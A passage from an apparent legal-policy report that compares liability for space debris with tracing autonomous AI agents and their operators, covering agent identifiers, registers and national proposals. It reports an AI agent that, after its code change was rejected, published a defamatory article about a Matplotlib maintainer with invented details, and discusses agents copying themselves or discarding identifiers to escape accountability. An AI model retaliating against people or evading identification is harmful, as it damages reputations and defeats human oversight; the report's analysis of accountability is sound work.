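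The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. Its ambassador explained later that day that Moscow had expected the satellite to come down, possibly with some parts landing near the Aleutian Islands, and that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed in the atmosphere. Canada's statement of claim, reproduced with the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes all but two of the recovered fragments as radioactive and some as lethally radioactive.

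Canadian teams searched until mid-October, with a break for the spring thaw. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, put the total cost at nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70, because it left out the cost of American help and of staff and equipment that it would have paid for anyway.

Attribution was easy because one fragment had Cyrillic lettering and Soviet officials admitted that debris in the Northwest Territories came from their satellite. It was less clear whether the Convention covered a clean-up. Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, just inside the one-year limit. It relied on absolute liability under Article II, on the Outer Space Treaty and on general principles of international law, including respect for its sovereignty. The debris had hurt nobody and landed mostly on uninhabited ground, so Canada argued that contamination made the land unfit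 for use and thereby damaged property.

Some lawyers argue that clean-up costs are a purely financial loss, which the Convention does not cover. Others, as Perry notes, treat them as the cost of repairing property. The second view is more persuasive because land that people cannot safely enter is damaged in any ordinary sense.

Nobody ruled on the question. Under the Convention, either government can demand a three-member claims commission if a year of diplomacy fails, but the commission's award is only a recommendation unless both have agreed to be bound. Canada and the Soviet Union never set one up. They held three rounds of talks in 1980 and signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981, in which the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and roughly a fifth of what the operation had cost.

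The protocol mentions neither the Convention nor liability, and Pedrazzi notes that the Soviet Union never expressly accepted that it was liable. Canada invoked the Convention, but no tribunal applied it. The Convention probably still helped, because Canada could point to a rule that the Soviet Union had accepted and did not need to prove that the reactor's design was careless. But more than three years passed between the crash and the settlement, and Canada had no way to force the Soviet Union to pay.

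In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space, under which compensation includes the cost of search, recovery and clean-up. The principles are not binding, but they would strengthen a claim like Canada's today.

The absence of other claims is weak evidence that the Convention has failed. Pedrazzi wrote in 2008 that space accidents had so far done very little serious harm to outsiders. Before the American space station Skylab scattered debris over Australia in July 1979, NASA's chief lawyer promised to pay for any proven damage. According to Schwartz and Berlin, nobody reported harm to people or property, and Australia made no claim.

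### What the space register leaves out

Canada easily learned whose satellite had crashed, but the Registration Convention is more useful when ownership is less obvious. Article II requires a launching state to record in a national register each object it launches into orbit or beyond. If an object has several launching states, they must choose one to register it.

Article IV of the Registration Convention requires the state of registry to give the UN the names of the launching states, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the object's general function, and basic details of its orbit. These details include how long the object takes to circle the Earth, the tilt of its path, and its highest and lowest points. Anyone can consult the UN register.

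A victim can use these details to identify a state, but not necessarily a company. Article IV does not require states to name the owner or operator, or to report that a satellite has stopped working or been transferred. A state may send additional information, but the only update it must send is that an object has left orbit, and it must do this only "to the greatest extent feasible".

Entries can also arrive late, because states need only report "as soon as practicable". According to Orbital Radar's reference page *Registration Convention*, reports vary widely in timeliness and detail. Some entries may never arrive, because the Convention binds only states that have joined it, sets no penalty for failing to register and has no fallback if several launching states cannot agree on which of them should register the object. A missing entry does not release a launching state from liability, but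 it leaves the victim to identify that state by other means.

Physical marks could help, but the Convention does not require them. Under Article V, a state must tell the UN if it has marked an object with its designator or registration number. The Convention would not have required the lettering that searchers found on the piece of Cosmos 954.

Fragments leave a larger gap in registration. A launching state remains liable for the pieces of a satellite that breaks up, but the duty to register arises at launch, so a satellite in a thousand pieces can still have a single registry entry. The National Research Council's *Orbital Debris* (1995) found that nobody could determine the origin of the vast majority of uncatalogued debris.

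Under Article VI of the Registration Convention, a state that cannot identify the object that damaged it can ask other states for help, especially those with tracking equipment. They must help as far as feasible, on terms that the governments still have to negotiate. Under the Liability Convention, a state that could not identify the launching state has one year to claim from when it does so, or from when it should have done so through a diligent search.

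## Disputes over who caused damage from space debris

A state that wants compensation under the Liability Convention must identify the object and the state that launched it, and show that the object caused the loss. If the damage happened in orbit, the claimant must also show that somebody was at fault.

Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 is still the only formal one on the public record, which may be incomplete. Lawyers report in Mondaq's *Yesterday's alleged Russian anti-satellite missile test may give rise to claims* that a South American state and an East Asian state confidentially settled another potential claim after a satellite fell. Most of the evidence on these disputes therefore comes from accidents that never led to a treaty claim.

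### Which object did the damage

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *New Avenues of Space Sustainability*, report that surveillance networks routinely track about 47,280 objects in orbit, of which about 15,800 are working satellites. A European Space Agency model estimates that about 1.5 million pieces are between 1 and 10 centimetres across, nearly all of them too small to track. Trackers therefore follow only about 3 per cent of the objects larger than a centimetre. According to Worthy (2025), in *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy*, most analysts consider anything above that size potentially lethal.

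Small pieces of debris are hard to detect because they reflect little sunlight and return weak radar echoes. If one destroys a satellite, the owner may never learn what hit it or which launching state to claim compensation from. Even a fragment that radar can track may have an unknown source. Nigel Akilimali, a law student, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) that fragments change orbit over the years and break up again in further collisions, which makes them hard to trace to the original satellite.

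Debris should be easier to identify on the ground, where people can recover it. About a tonne of debris falls to Earth every week, according to The Irish Times' *Watch the skies* (2026). On 30 December 2024, a metal ring about 2.5 metres across landed at Mukuku, a village in southern Kenya. The Kenya Space Agency took custody of the ring and said it weighed about 500 kilograms. The agency initially thought the ring had separated from a rocket, and it promised to pursue the matter under international space law.

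The astronomer Jonathan McDowell reviewed the possible sources in *The possible reentry in Kenya on 2024 Dec 30*. The most likely is an adapter that held two satellites on an Ariane 5 rocket in July 2008. It has a ring of about the right diameter, and its projected path crossed Nairobi about 40 minutes before the reported fall. But the US Space Force put its re-entry at least eight hours after the fall, the path seems to have run slightly north of the county, and the whole adapter weighed only 440 kilograms. The timing difference may mean little, because the Space Force had published no orbital data on the adapter for a week and is poor at tracking objects in low orbits close to the equator.

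The other candidate is an American Centaur rocket stage that carried a secret satellite into orbit in 2004. It passed directly over the county about five hours before the ring fell, but the Space Force was still publishing new orbital data for it three hours afterwards. McDowell was not fully convinced that the ring came from space.

Kenya could claim from France if the ring came from the Ariane 5, or from the United States if it came from the Centaur. If the ring is ordinary machinery, neither country owes anything. Kenya would not have to prove that either government was at fault, but it would have to know which one to claim from. The Kenya Space Agency's *Press Releases* page, which has entries up to April 2025, lists its original statement and a rebuttal of disinformation from two days later, but no finding on the ring's origin. The delay may not prevent a claim, because the one-year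 deadline would run only from when Kenya identified the launching state, or reasonably should have.

### Which state launched it

Investigators sometimes know which object was involved but still disagree about which state is responsible for it. On 10 February 2009, the working American communications satellite Iridium 33 hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, about 785 kilometres above northern Siberia. It was the first collision between two intact satellites, and according to Worthy it created more than 2,200 new trackable fragments.

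Russia was clearly the launching state of Cosmos 2251. The launching state of Iridium 33 is harder to identify, as von der Dunk (2009) explains in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third-Party Kind*. Iridium, a private company, bought the launch itself, and the satellite went up on a Russian rocket from Baikonur, the spaceport Russia runs in Kazakhstan. On a literal reading of the Convention, this makes Russia and Kazakhstan launching states but not the United States, which never registered the satellite with the UN.

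Some scholars reply that a state procures a launch whenever one of its companies does. Von der Dunk thinks this strays from the text. American law at the time also gave this reading little support, since a company did not need a launch licence if it only ordered a launch from someone else.

Even if the United States counted as a launching state, Russia would still be a launching state of both satellites. The Convention sets out how states that launch together divide the compensation they owe to others, but it has no rule for a claim by one of them against another. Von der Dunk concludes that the Convention would not apply to the collision. This is awkward for Russia because the Soviet Union had insisted that private companies not be parties to the treaties in their own right, and a private company's choice of rocket was now an obstacle to any Russian claim.

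A later victim of the debris would be in a better position on this point. Von der Dunk argues that if a fragment hit a French satellite, France would not have to show which of the two satellites the fragment came from. It could trace the fragment to the collision and claim from the states concerned, but it would have to prove that one of those states was at fault for the collision.

### Whether the object caused the damage

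Investigators can rarely inspect a failed satellite in orbit, so its owner may be unable to tell whether debris, a solar storm or a manufacturing defect caused the failure. This happened with Galaxy 15, an American television satellite that stopped responding to commands on 5 April 2010. Its builder suspected a geomagnetic storm that struck the same morning. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* warned that this might never be confirmed, because experts had no good way to match space weather to particular malfunctions. If the builder had suspected debris instead, a claimant would have had the same difficulty proving the cause.

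Galaxy 15 is also the closest case in space to an abandoned agent that keeps acting. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zombie satellite forces other spacecraft to get out of its way*, industry officials knew of no earlier uncontrolled satellite that had stayed electronically active. Galaxy 15 kept its solar panels facing the Sun and its antennas facing the Earth as it drifted east along the geostationary belt, the crowded ring of orbits where satellites appear to stand still in the sky. The danger was that it would act as an "open microphone", as The Space Review put it, picking up signals meant for its neighbours and rebroadcasting them. There was no near-term risk of a collision.

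Its operator, Intelsat, sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to move the satellite or turn off its transmitter, but none worked. It then tried a stronger signal, meant to overload the power system and force a shutdown, but that also failed.

The first satellite in Galaxy 15's path was AMC 11, which relayed channels such as MTV to cable systems across the United States. Its owner, SES, planned to bring a second satellite alongside and switch traffic between the two as Galaxy 15 passed. Intelsat lent a powerful antenna in Maryland so that engineers could aim signals at the right satellite. Intelsat expected Galaxy 15 to lose power that summer, but it stayed powered until December. SatNews (2011) reports that the battery then drained, the command unit reset and the satellite began responding to commands again. It adds that nobody had reported interference.

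A claim against Galaxy 15's launching state would have failed because there was no damage. Even a lost broadcast might not have counted as damage, since it could be considered a purely financial loss. It is less clear whether SES could have recovered the cost of its precautions. Lawyers writing for Mondaq thought that claims over a Russian missile test might include the cost of steering satellites away from the debris.

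Intelsat was known, solvent and trying hard to help, but for eight months it could not control its satellite Galaxy 15, just as the programmer who destroyed the keys to the translation-selling agent could not control that agent. The main difference is that Galaxy 15 could only drift and retransmit the signals it received, and operators of neighbouring satellites knew weeks in advance when it would arrive, whereas an AI agent can choose a new target at any moment.

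### Whether anyone was at fault

A literal approach to fault leads to the strange conclusion that Iridium was to blame for the 2009 collision, even though the obvious culprit was Cosmos 2251, a Russian satellite that had probably been out of control since 1995. Von der Dunk points out that fault normally means choosing badly between at least two courses of action. By 2009 nobody in Russia could steer Cosmos 2251, but Iridium could steer its own satellite, Iridium 33, and a spokesperson said the company could have moved it if it had received a precise warning.

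Iridium's best defence is that it had no such warning. The analyst T. S. Kelso found that public Pentagon data had predicted a miss of 584 metres, with a margin of error of several kilometres. An operator that moved for every prediction this uncertain would waste a lot of fuel. Russia would have been largely at fault if it had known of the danger and not warned Iridium, but it denied knowing.

Other commentators blamed Russia for letting the satellite become debris. Von der Dunk answers that no rule required Russia to move a failing satellite out of the way in 1993, when it launched Cosmos 2251, or in 1995. The relevant international guidelines date from 2007 and are voluntary. It is also unclear whether the satellite failed suddenly or its operators saw the failure coming.

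The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* reports that Russia said Iridium should have moved its satellite, while Iridium said it had no duty to avoid a collision even if it knew one was coming. Iridium's position is hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty's requirement of due regard for other states' interests. Neither side could prove fault because the information was conflicting and there was little tracking data for that region of orbit.

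They also had little reason to try, since Iridium had a spare satellite ready and Russia had lost only a defunct one. The deadline for claims between them passed in February 2010, and according to LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability*, no state has ever pursued one.

Chen and colleagues blame poor tracking for making fault liability in orbit "nearly inoperative". That explains the problem well for small fragments but only partly here, since everyone knew which two satellites had collided. The lawyers also lacked an agreed standard of conduct. A similar case might be easier today. Since September 2024, an American rule has required operators of many satellites in low orbit to dispose of them within five years of the end of their missions. Breaking that rule would be useful evidence of fault, but the rule covers only satellites with an American communications licence.

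The Convention does not protect a launching state's own nationals, so the Otero family of Naples, Florida, had to argue about fault even though the damage was on the ground and almost nothing else was in doubt. In March 2021, NASA controllers released a 2.6-tonne pallet of old batteries from the International Space Station, expecting it to burn up in the atmosphere. On 8 March 2024, a 1.6-pound (0.7-kilogram) metal post from the pallet crashed through the Oteros' roof while their son Daniel was in the next room.

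The military recorded the re-entry at 2.29 p.m., and the family's security cameras recorded the crash at 2.34. Alejandro Otero called and emailed NASA but got no answer, and the agency contacted him only after a local news station ran the story. NASA then compared the metal post with the hardware it had released, analysed the metal and confirmed the match.

In May 2024, three members of the family claimed a total of $84,480.83 for losses their insurance had not covered, including distress and interrupted business. Worthy, their lawyer, first argued that the United States was absolutely liable to its own citizens, as it would be to foreigners. NASA initially maintained that the family could use only the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims against the government for negligence but not for strict liability.

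Worthy therefore argued negligence as well. NASA's inspector general had reported in January 2021, six weeks before the release, that the agency's debris models lacked sufficient data. That finding was mainly about protecting spacecraft, so it offers limited support for the family's complaint that NASA had misjudged what would survive re-entry. Worthy also relied on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court presume negligence when an accident would not normally happen without it. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise.

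NASA offered to settle in November 2024 and paid the family and its insurer a combined $44,151.22, just over half of what the family alone had claimed. No court ruled on either argument, so both remain unresolved for future claims by Americans whose homes are hit by government debris.

### When a satellite's own software chooses the manoeuvre

Operators increasingly let satellites steer themselves, and a satellite may eventually hit one object while avoiding another. War on the Rocks reports that SpaceX made tens of thousands of autonomous manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the first half of 2024. According to Chen and colleagues, the company reported 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres by its Starlink satellites from June to November 2025, more than 800 a day.

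The launching state would be the same whether a person or a program chose the manoeuvre. Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, explains that software is a component of the space object, so the usual rules apply to it. Fault is harder to determine. *Space AI* (2025) notes that international law gives no guidance on how to judge fault when an accident results from a model's error or from conditions unlike those in its training data. Martin and Freeland also ask how anyone could readily define and prove fault in such a case.

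Chatzipanagiotis would judge fault by whether people, before the accident, had trained the system on enough good data, tested it properly, kept it up to date, warned its users about its limits and left a way for a human to step in. Chatzipanagiotis also suggests treating human performance as a minimum, so that there would be fault if the satellite caused damage that a reasonable person operating a conventional spacecraft would most likely have avoided. This test is no use for tasks that no human could perform, and it is too lenient where software normally performs better than people.

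Another space lawyer, G. A. Long, disagrees. Chatzipanagiotis reports Long's view that an intelligent satellite's decision is not the fault of any person the state answers for, although the state remains responsible under the Outer Space Treaty. That would leave a victim with a responsible state but no way to meet the Convention's fault test. Chatzipanagiotis's approach is more practical because people still decide whether a system is ready to fly.

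A claimant would also have to show that the human mistake caused the collision. Chatzipanagiotis thinks claimants may often fail to show this, because a system that learns and acts on its own can do things its operators could not foresee. This objection is strongest if the law requires operators to foresee the exact manoeuvre. But anyone who installs collision-avoidance software can foresee that it will sometimes steer the wrong way, and a tribunal could reasonably treat that as enough.

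Making every launching state strictly liable in orbit would remove the argument about fault, but Chatzipanagiotis doubts that it would solve anything, because both sides in a satellite collision take part in space activity. Suppose a $50 million satellite and a $200 million satellite collide and destroy each other. If each state had to pay for the other's loss, the state with the cheaper satellite would pay $150 million more than it received, even if the other satellite had caused the crash. Chatzipanagiotis also thinks it unrealistic to expect states to amend the treaties, and prefers non-binding traffic rules and technical standards, supplemented by insurance and national law.

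### Presumed fault, shared data and pooled funds

A presumption of fault would require the operator, rather than the victim, to produce the evidence. In the Cosmos 2251 case, Russia would have had to explain how the satellite failed and why it could not have been moved to a safer orbit first. That seems fair, since only the operator has the engineering records. Worthy's use of *res ipsa loquitur* was a domestic version of the same idea. But a presumption requires an identified defendant, so it would not help the owner of a satellite hit by an unidentified fragment.

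A modest standard of proof might help a claimant. The Liability Convention does not set a standard, and Akilimali argues that a claimant should only have to show that its account is more likely than not. Akilimali cites as precedent the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which the tribunal accepted the available scientific evidence without demanding absolute proof. But suppose debris destroys a satellite in an orbit where 60 per cent of the fragments come from one state's broken rocket. That state is more likely than not the source, but a tribunal that relied only on those odds would blame the wrong state in 40 per cent of such cases.

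Shared tracking data would give tribunals better evidence than probabilities. Chen and colleagues call for common standards for tracking objects before a collision and documenting where the data came from. After the 2009 collision, the United States agreed to share orbital data with Russia and others, although according to The Space Review the arrangement was already in preparation. Much of the best data still belongs to armed forces and private companies, so Chen and colleagues propose that an independent non-profit organisation oversee the sharing. Akilimali suggests that neutral experts assess conflicting evidence.

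Better surveillance cannot establish the origin of most debris already in orbit. A new sensor may detect a fragment that nobody could see before, but it cannot show where that fragment had been. Akilimali concedes that better surveillance would mainly help with future break-ups.

Pooled funds could pay for some losses without anyone having to trace the debris. Chen and colleagues propose insurance that pays as soon as a defined event, such as a collision, occurs, so the satellite's owner would not have to wait for a dispute over attribution to end. The space insurance market is small for this purpose. Insurers collect roughly $500 to $600 million a year in premiums, and the loss of one satellite, SpainSat NG2, in late 2025 led to claims of about $400 million.

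Chen and colleagues also want operators to pay a deposit, refunded once they have safely disposed of their satellites. The deposits would form a protected fund to support debris removal. No state has yet passed a law to create one. A deposit would give a company in financial trouble a reason to bring its satellites down before it closed, and would leave some money behind if it did not. But the fund would pay for removing debris, so a satellite owner whose property had already been hit would still need insurance or a successful claim.

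## Identifying an agent and the person behind it

An AI agent leaves records nearly everywhere it goes, in server logs, payment systems and the accounts it uses, unlike a fragment of space debris, which is hard to trace because it carries no record of its origin. But several companies hold the agent's records, and most of them will not tell a stranger who their customer is.

A victim has to show which agent did the harm, which account the agent was using, and who controlled that account. The account may be a server rental, login, wallet or cryptographic key. Failing to prove any one of the three can defeat a claim. Even a victim who is 90 per cent sure of each, with independent chances of error, is only 73 per cent sure that all three are right.

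### Logs, payments and model accounts

If an agent has no identifier, investigators depend on records that companies keep for other reasons. The host of a rented server usually has a customer name, a payment method and a log of the internet addresses used to sign in. Its logs may also show that the agent connected to the victim's website at the time of the attack, which helps link the attack to the agent.

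Server logs are usually the first evidence to disappear. Hosts delete them on a schedule, internet providers reassign home IP addresses to other households, and a customer who deletes a server normally destroys the agent's stored data with it. If a host keeps its logs for 90 days, a victim who takes two months to find a lawyer and six more weeks to get a court order will be nearly two weeks too late. A lawyer can ask the host to preserve the logs in the meantime, but must first identify the host.

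Payment records may link a server to the person who rented it long after the server has gone, because banks in the European Union and the United States generally have to keep the records that identify a customer for five years after the account closes. If the person paid with a stolen card, however, the records lead to the cardholder instead. A blockchain keeps a payment permanently but shows only a wallet's address, so investigators need an exchange or another business that knows who owns the wallet.

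The model's provider may have the most revealing records, including the operator's instructions and the agent's replies, which could show whether the operator ordered the attack. Providers often delete this material within weeks, and if an operator uses several providers, each has only part of it. If the agent runs an open-weight model on the operator's own computer, no provider has these records.

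Sometimes the record survives but the person it names is no longer the right one. The card on file may belong to an employee who has left, or the contract to a company that has dissolved. Even an up-to-date account may not contain a real name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a service with user accounts can already attribute an agent's actions to a user, but some of these services have only a pseudonym for that user.

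### What Scott Shambaugh found out

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code. Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take part. The agent then researched his past work and published a 1,100-word article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

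The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines and connect to whichever models they like. The Shamblog explains that no central company controlled such agents or could shut them down. Whoever set one up was responsible in theory, but nobody knew who that was.

The link between the act and the agent was the easiest to establish. Using a method a reader had suggested, Shambaugh compiled the account's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The Shamblog reports that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article eight hours into that period. Shambaugh later estimated a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI and a 20 per cent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack. These are one victim's estimates. Activity at all hours is good evidence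 that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence about who chose the target, since an operator can give one instruction and leave the software running.

Anyone could see the agent's GitHub account, but not who was paying for its server or models. Shambaugh invited the operator to get in touch, anonymously if necessary, and asked them to send a unique code privately, then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the agent without revealing their name. A reader shared the result of an image search on the agent's profile picture, but it led only to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

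The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that someone anonymously came forward as the agent's operator in mid-February. This person called the agent a social experiment and said it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words, and it kept running for six days after the attack. The agent was therefore untraceable and badly supervised, but it had not been abandoned.

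The Shamblog gives two reasons to believe the claim: the person could publish on the agent's blog, and supplied a personality file that matched one the agent had posted. Both suggest that the person controlled the agent's accounts, although someone who had broken into them could have done the same. Shambaugh still calls the operator "anonymous and unverifiable". Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic group but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. Nobody appears to have named the operator publicly since.

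Some of the evidence is gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* quotes a notice on the agent's GitHub profile announcing that the operator was deleting the virtual machine and server, which would make the agent's internal structure "unrecoverable". Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. Together, GitHub, the hosting company and the model companies might still identify the operator. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order such companies to disclose what they know, though judges usually want evidence of a genuine claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker.

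A second false publication about Shambaugh that week had a different outcome. The technology news site Ars Technica ran an article about the attack with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Within days the site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame, and the publisher had a reputation to lose.

### How an agent identifier works

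An agent identifier is a lasting mark that distinguishes one agent from others. Outsiders can check it, and it may link the agent to a responsible person. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in December 2023, proposed a similar identifier, unique to each running agent and comparable to a business registration, that would include information about the agent's user. The identifier would be optional in many settings, but a business could require one before a sensitive transaction, such as one involving money or private data. OpenAI also warned that bad actors would have a strong incentive to forge identifiers.

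Chan and colleagues developed the idea further by giving an identifier to each "agent instance", which is one running copy of an agent with its own user, memory and tools. Two people may use the same model for different purposes, so an identifier for the model alone would reveal little about either of them. Chan and colleagues also describe "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions. The name need not be public, just as passers-by can read a car's number plate but only some authorities can look up the driver.

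Suppose the furniture company had registered its ordering agent before the company failed. A director would have proved the company's identity to the register's operator, perhaps with a national electronic ID. The agent's software would have created two linked numbers: a private key, which it kept secret, and a public key, which anyone could see. The operator would then have recorded the public key beside the company's name.

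When the agent orders timber, it uses the private key to calculate a signature from the exact text of the order. The supplier checks this signature with the public key:

signature = Sign(private key, order)

Verify(public key, order, signature) = valid or invalid

The check fails if anyone has changed the order or signed it with a different key. If it succeeds, the supplier looks at the register to see whether the entry is still in force and what the agent may buy.

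The company can sign a mandate that limits the agent's authority, for example to orders of up to $5,000. If the ordering agent uses another agent to book lorries, it can sign a narrower mandate for that agent, limited to $300. The haulier can follow the signatures from the booking agent back through the ordering agent to the company. No party in this chain can pass on more authority than it has.

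A credential also needs an expiry date. This is the most useful feature for abandoned agents because it takes effect even if nobody notices that the operator has gone. If a credential lasts 30 days and the company dissolves at a random point in that period, suppliers will go on accepting the agent's orders for 15 days on average and 30 at most. A one-year credential would be much less useful because it would have a one in three chance of outlasting the eight months left on the company's server rental.

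Expiry works only if a person has to renew the credential. Websites renew their security certificates automatically, and an agent that could do the same would keep its credential for as long as it ran. But if renewal requires a person, some harmless agents will stop too. The bird newsletter would lapse if the retired teacher spent two months in hospital, unless the register allowed a grace period or let the teacher name a deputy.

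Revocation cancels a credential before it expires so that others know to stop dealing with the agent, but it does not switch the agent off. The operator can revoke a credential after a security breach, and the register would also need rules on when a court, heir or liquidator may do so. Businesses that check the register for each transaction will refuse the agent immediately, while a supplier that downloads the list once a night may accept its orders for another day.

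Several technical standards already cover parts of this process. Blycha and colleagues list the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other. OAuth 2.1 handles permissions, SPIFFE identifies running software, and Microsoft sells an identity service for companies' agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents, mainly for organisations that manage their own agents.

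These tools do little to show which person is behind an account, especially between strangers. In 2025, Chan and colleagues knew of no authentication system for dealings between agents comparable to those for human users, and of none for other parties who might answer for an agent, such as an insurer.

### What a register would record

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, would register each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation. A government department's system would refuse to deal with any agent that did not present a valid credential. The state would run the register or accredit whoever did, and could keep an agent's legal record even if its model ran abroad.

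AULA also covers agents that have created or instructed other agents. Revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it. A log records how long the agent kept running after losing its authority, which would be useful evidence in a dispute over losses in that period.

Registration, which Blycha and colleagues propose for agents whose deployer has dissolved, is only a partial answer. If a company registers an agent and later dissolves, the record leads to a company that no longer exists, and the credential stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it. AULA would therefore need a link to the companies register, so that a dissolution cancels the credential. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical testing among their open questions, so nobody yet knows how well the system would withstand deliberate fraud.

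The European Union's AI Act creates a database with a much narrower purpose. Providers must register most of the Act's listed high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and public authorities must register their use of them. An entry describes a product and its provider, not each running copy. Private companies that use a registered system generally don't have to register themselves. The database could help a victim find the developer of a registered system, but an agent that orders timber, writes articles or sells translations would not normally be in it.

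AULA requires a person behind every agent. Dean Ball's proposal in Hyperdimensional would instead let self-supporting agents with no human user have their own identifiers, so that businesses could trade with lawful ones. It would also blacklist agents that commit crimes and freeze their assets.

| Design | What has an entry | Who is behind the entry | What happens to an agent with no operator |
|---|---|---|---|
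| AULA | Each agent | At least one identified person or organisation | Government systems refuse it if it has no valid credential |
| Ball's proposal | Each agent, or each family of models | A human user, if there is one | It can trade unless it is on a blacklist |
| EU database | Each listed high-risk system, as a product | The provider, and any public authority using it | Nothing changes |

Ball's approach has the advantage of keeping an agent's earnings within reach of the law. He argues that a complete ban would drive such agents into crime, as prohibition did with the drug trade. But if an identifier has no person behind it, a victim can claim only from the agent's own wallet, which may be empty. Allowing such identifiers may also encourage operators to present their agents as independent. A register that accepted such agents would need to record who launched them.

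Any register can also become out of date. The UN's register of space objects does because states need not report that a satellite has stopped working, and a register of agents would too unless somebody had a duty to report that an operator had gone.

### Estonia's ID codes and Vietnam's draft law

In June 2026, the Estonian government announced plans to give AI agents official digital identities. The government said these would let people and companies automate work without giving an agent access to all their data, according to Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026). Aldane (2026), in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*, reports that the identities are also meant for tracking decisions made by AI systems.

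According to *Built for Delegation*, a personal account by the Estonian government's former chief information officer (Ilves, 2026), the plan extends a system that Estonians already use to act for one another, and gives agents neither new rights nor legal personhood. Some coverage made the plan sound more radical than it was, such as a Bloomberg headline announcing that Estonia would grant bots "legal rights".

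Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies use. The code appears on invoices and class lists, but someone else's code is useless without that person's ID card or phone and the passcodes. An accountant can file a company's taxes under her own code because the company has recorded what she may do and for how long. The tax and customs system alone has more than 190 permissions.

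In the design Ilves describes, a person could request a linked machine identity. It would have the same format as a personal code but probably begin with a 9, and the state would keep it in a separate register tied to its owner. One person may run dozens of agents and replace them often, so all of them could act through a single machine identity.

This ties an account very firmly to a person, but it is weaker at tying an act to a particular agent. If one of a dozen agents sends a threatening message, the code identifies the owner but may not show which agent sent it. That hardly matters for compensation, since the owner answers for all twelve, but it matters more when someone wants to stop the dangerous agent without stopping the other eleven. An Estonian code would at least help after an owner's death, because public registers share the same personal code and a recorded death could in principle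 cancel all of that person's mandates.

In August 2026, Ilves said the design was still under discussion. The working assumption was that people would request a code, so the plan would not by itself cover operators who wanted to stay anonymous or lived abroad.

Vietnam's plan covers far more than agents. On 26 October 2026, the public security minister, Lương Tam Quang, presented a draft Law on Electronic Identification and Authentication to the National Assembly. It would extend identification from people and organisations to goods, property, places, transactions, software and digital services, according to Viet Nam News' *Public security ministry proposes new law to tackle online fraud* (2026). The government's newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, calls this goal "định danh vạn vật" (identifying everything) in *Nhằm xử lý triệt để tài khoản ảo, lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026).

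The draft's five groups of things to identify do not name AI agents, but "applications, software and digital services" is broad enough to include them. An electronic identity would not make an agent a legal person or determine who pays for the harm the agent does.

The draft was not yet law in early November. Viet Nam News' *NA to scrutinise laws on data security, e-identification and authentication* (2026) reports that the Assembly scheduled a discussion of it for 4 November. Privacy was among the main concerns, and Viet Nam News' *Electronic identification must go hand in hand with privacy protection* reports a minister's assurance that identification and privacy would have to advance together.

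### Operators who will not register

A person who plans to defraud strangers with an agent has no reason to register it honestly. Supporters of registers accept this, but they expect other people to refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would make those agents less useful. Chan and colleagues compare this to web browsers, which warn users about sites without a secure connection. Websites adopt secure connections voluntarily because visitors would otherwise stay away.

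Some businesses already have a commercial reason to ask who is behind an agent. Chan and colleagues cite a man who fraudulently obtained more than $10 million in music royalties by automating both the songwriting and the listening. A platform that loses money this way has good reason to make it harder for one person to pose as thousands of listeners.

A business can refuse unregistered agents only if it can recognise them, but an agent without a credential can claim to be a person. To keep such agents out, a website would also have to ask human visitors to prove that they are people. Ball accepts this and says that human users will also need a unique identifier.

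Registration is more promising for forgotten agents than for criminal ones, because most operators who die, go bankrupt or lose interest were never trying to avoid responsibility. A system that only honest people use could therefore still cover most forgotten agents. The furniture company, for example, had no wish to hide and would probably have registered its agent if its suppliers had required registration before giving it credit.

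### Copies and borrowed names

An agent that copies itself can also copy its private key. Outsiders will then see several agents with one identifier and may be unable to tell which did the harm. If the same operator is responsible for all of them, this does little to weaken a claim for compensation. Theft of the key is a serious problem, because the thief's agent can sign orders in an innocent company's name. Sealed hardware can prevent this by keeping the key inside one processor, so that a copy running elsewhere needs its own credential.

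A copy can also discard its identifier and start again as an unknown agent. It would then lose access to any business that requires a credential. This would hurt an agent that sells translations, but not one that publishes insults on its own website.

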